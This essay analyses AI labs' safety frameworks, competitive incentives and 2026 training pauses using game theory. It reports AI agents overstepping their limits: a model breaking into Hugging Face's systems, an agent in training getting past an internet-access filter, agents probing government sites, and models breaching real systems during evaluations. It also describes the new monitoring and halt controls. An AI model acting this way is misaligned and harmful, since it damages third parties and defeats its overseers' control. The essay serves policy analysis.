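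GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second reason, which has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company with no competitors would have some of the same incentive, since a pause would cost it revenue too.

Anthropic still promises to hold back in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed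 their safety, and hold back until it does.

The clauses make no promise about a close race against a careless rival. Taken at face value, they describe a company in an assurance game, except when it is far enough ahead to stop. If two evenly matched developers both adopted them, neither would have to stop first. Both could be careful indefinitely, or both could race, without breaking their commitments.

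Anthropic also defines the trigger and decides when a model has met it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, they would have to multiply it by 81.

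Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if automation merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define. A rival that wanted to rely on Anthropic's promise would therefore have to trust both its measurements and its future revisions. The April revision also added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording allows the company to pause alone but does not commit it to do so.

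Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to slower development. Anthropic's old pledge did not visibly slow its competitors between 2023 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against the model, because a pledge that a company can rewrite is not a credible commitment, and Anthropic never paused under the pledge, so rivals had no pause to respond to.

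### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

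Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's are at 80. If a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 40, the clause lets OpenAI drop to 41, provided the overall risk hardly changes. Other careful companies with the same clause could do the same. None of them could go below 40, so the clause cannot start a downward spiral among careful companies, but one careless company can lead them all to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

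OpenAI's reasoning is strongest for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on another model prevent little. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because each model that escapes its developer's control is a separate source of danger.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contain a broader condition, which does not require the company to show that a rival has already released something dangerous. The company recommends some safeguards to the whole industry because they would do little for society unless others adopted them too, and it says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

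Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has no clause about lowering safeguards, but its thresholds can have a similar effect. They depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and on a natural reading, a model no longer does so once a rival has released one with the same abilities.

All of these companies also promise some measures whatever their rivals do. Anthropic, for instance, commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to keeping or improving its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The measures that the companies make conditional on rivals are mostly the expensive ones, such as holding back a model that a competitor could match.

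### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that a company can sometimes stop work even if its competitors don't. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In early August, OpenAI's tests could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

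On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for deployment, and that its largest planned run of such training was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said these measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their training runs for "as long as it takes to get there", meaning until the runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

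The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, not just before its release. OpenAI therefore kept its promise at some sacrifice, without using the clause about rivals. But it was less prepared than it had intended to be. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

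The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and made it conditional on confidence in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

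Two competitors took smaller steps. Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

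No other developer stopped in response. In August, while OpenAI held back its training, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its own pause, and launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

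### Limits on the pace of AI, or repairs?

Each pause with a known trigger followed a failure or a worrying test result in the company's own systems, and was to last until the company had fixed the problem. No company made its pause depend on what rivals did, and none promised to develop more slowly afterwards. The pauses were like an airline grounding its aircraft until a fault is repaired, without taking a view on how fast aviation should grow.

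OpenAI's later statements fit this reading. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without internet access, and that monitors automatically stop the work if a model reaches the internet anyway. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures address the kind of failure that occurred on 20 September, but they don't limit how capable the next model may be.

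Some of the repairs do slow a developer slightly while they last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, that would slow research by roughly a tenth. OpenAI accepted the overhead without asking competitors to do the same.

A company can have selfish reasons for restraint. If its agent breaks into another company's systems, it can face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. An agent that escapes its test environment may damage the developer's own network. By August both OpenAI and Anthropic faced growing scrutiny over such incidents. The company whose model misbehaves bears these losses itself, whereas a global catastrophe would harm every company, whoever caused it.

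An example with invented numbers shows how far such reasons go. Suppose another incident would cost a company 100. Pausing costs it 4 in revenue. If its rival carries on, the company also loses 6 to the rival as customers switch. The table shows the company's payoff compared with both companies carrying on, depending on how much the pause lowers the chance of another incident.

| Fall in the chance of an incident | It pauses alone | Both pause | It carries on alone | Result |
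|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 10 | 16 | 6 | Pausing is dominant |
| 7 percentage points | −3 | 3 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 percentage points | −8 | −2 | 6 | Deadlock |

Just after a break-in, a pause may close an obvious hole. This is worth so much to the company that it pauses regardless of what its rival does. Once it has made the most useful repairs, each further pause prevents less. When a pause is worth less than 10 points, the company would rather carry on, although both companies would still be better off pausing together down to 4 points. A company can therefore be sincere both when it pauses alone in August and when it asks for a common rule in September.

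If an incident would also cost the public 1,000, even the pause in the last row would save the public 20. The company has no reason to count that saving, so it resumes earlier than is best for the public.

The pauses may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so by the second pause it had a new flagship to sell while it repaired its training systems. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and two weeks is short by comparison. A delay of that length matters more against American competitors, since Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within two days of each other that September.

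### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

At the World Economic Forum a month before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Hassabis and Amodei spoke about a joint pause, and both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators acted. Semafor connects Anthropic's decision with those remarks.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. The only step it commits Anthropic to taking alone is admitting outside evaluators. It lists coordination on the pace of development among the steps that need other companies and governments.

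Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the evaluator scheme, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither man committed his company to slow down on its own. Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together, and offered Meta's delayed model as an example of what a company can do by itself.

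Altman's promise to admit evaluators is a clear case of one developer copying another's restraint, as companies do in an assurance game. But this measure requires little sacrifice. The company gives up some secrecy and some control over its reputation, but it can keep training at full speed.

### Are the evaluators in place?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but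 it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI had by then promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but had not announced that any evaluators had started.

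Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors on site. But the developer chooses its own evaluators, who have no regulatory power behind them. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open in later negotiations, which suggests that publicity and METR's own terms had some effect.

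CNA also notes that companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. The evaluators could still support a limit on the pace of development by making it harder for a company to hide its progress from rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. To do this, they would need information on computing power and training, which Anthropic lists as commercially sensitive. The present scheme is therefore more useful for judging how dangerous a company's models are than for showing competitors how fast the company is progressing.

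### The objection that such calls protect incumbents

Critics have long suspected that leading AI companies ask for limits to keep competitors out. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to control regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Large developers can afford audits and lawyers more easily than new ones can, and a slowdown that preserves everyone's rank benefits the company in the lead.

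Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic also writes in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. These positions address the complaint that regulation hurts small companies better than the complaint that it protects the leading ones, because a rule that exempts small companies can still stop a large rival from catching up.

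A limit's form determines how much it favours the leader. Suppose one company has reached a capability of 100 and another 60. If a rule lets each advance by 20% a year, they stand at 120 and 72 a year later, and the gap has grown from 40 to 48. If the rule instead sets a shared ceiling of 110, the leader soon has to stop, and a follower that improves by 50% a year catches up in about 18 months. A company that asked for a ceiling while it was ahead would therefore be giving up its lead, whereas one that asked only for licences or equal percentage limits might be protecting it.

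Firms' self-interest also doesn't make a rule bad. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the public can gain from limits that firms want for their own sake. The objection is a good reason to examine whom a particular proposal would burden, but not to reject every limit that a large company supports.

### Which payoffs the conduct fits

Pausing after a company's own model misbehaves looks like a dominant strategy, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI paused while its competitors were releasing models, and gave no sign that it would have continued if they had been more aggressive. The claim that holding back alone is always too damaging for a developer is therefore false.

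For the overall pace of AI, the evidence fits an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma better than a game in which restraint is the dominant strategy. Companies say they want a common limit, but none has adopted a lasting one alone. Public statements can't show whether the game is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but companies' responses when a rival stops first might. OpenAI's September pause looks like a test of this, and its competitors kept releasing models, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

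But the competitors might have done the same in an assurance game. OpenAI had said it would resume when it had better safeguards, so a competitor had no reason to think that pausing too would lead to a lasting joint pause. Models like Opus 5.5 must also have been nearly finished before OpenAI stopped, and a company might release a completed model while being willing to slow the next one. The competitors may also have thought their own systems were safer, in which case they would have gained little from a pause.

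Anthropic's clause about competitors with strong safety measures would provide a better test. Once every rival had shown restraint, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to break the commitment, while one in an assurance game would want to keep it. For the test to work, Anthropic must be able to verify its rivals' safety, and no company's evaluators yet make that possible. A government could create a similar test sooner by offering the leading developers a specific, inspected limit that takes effect only once all of them accept it. A company that had asked for a common rule would then have to accept the limit or explain its refusal.
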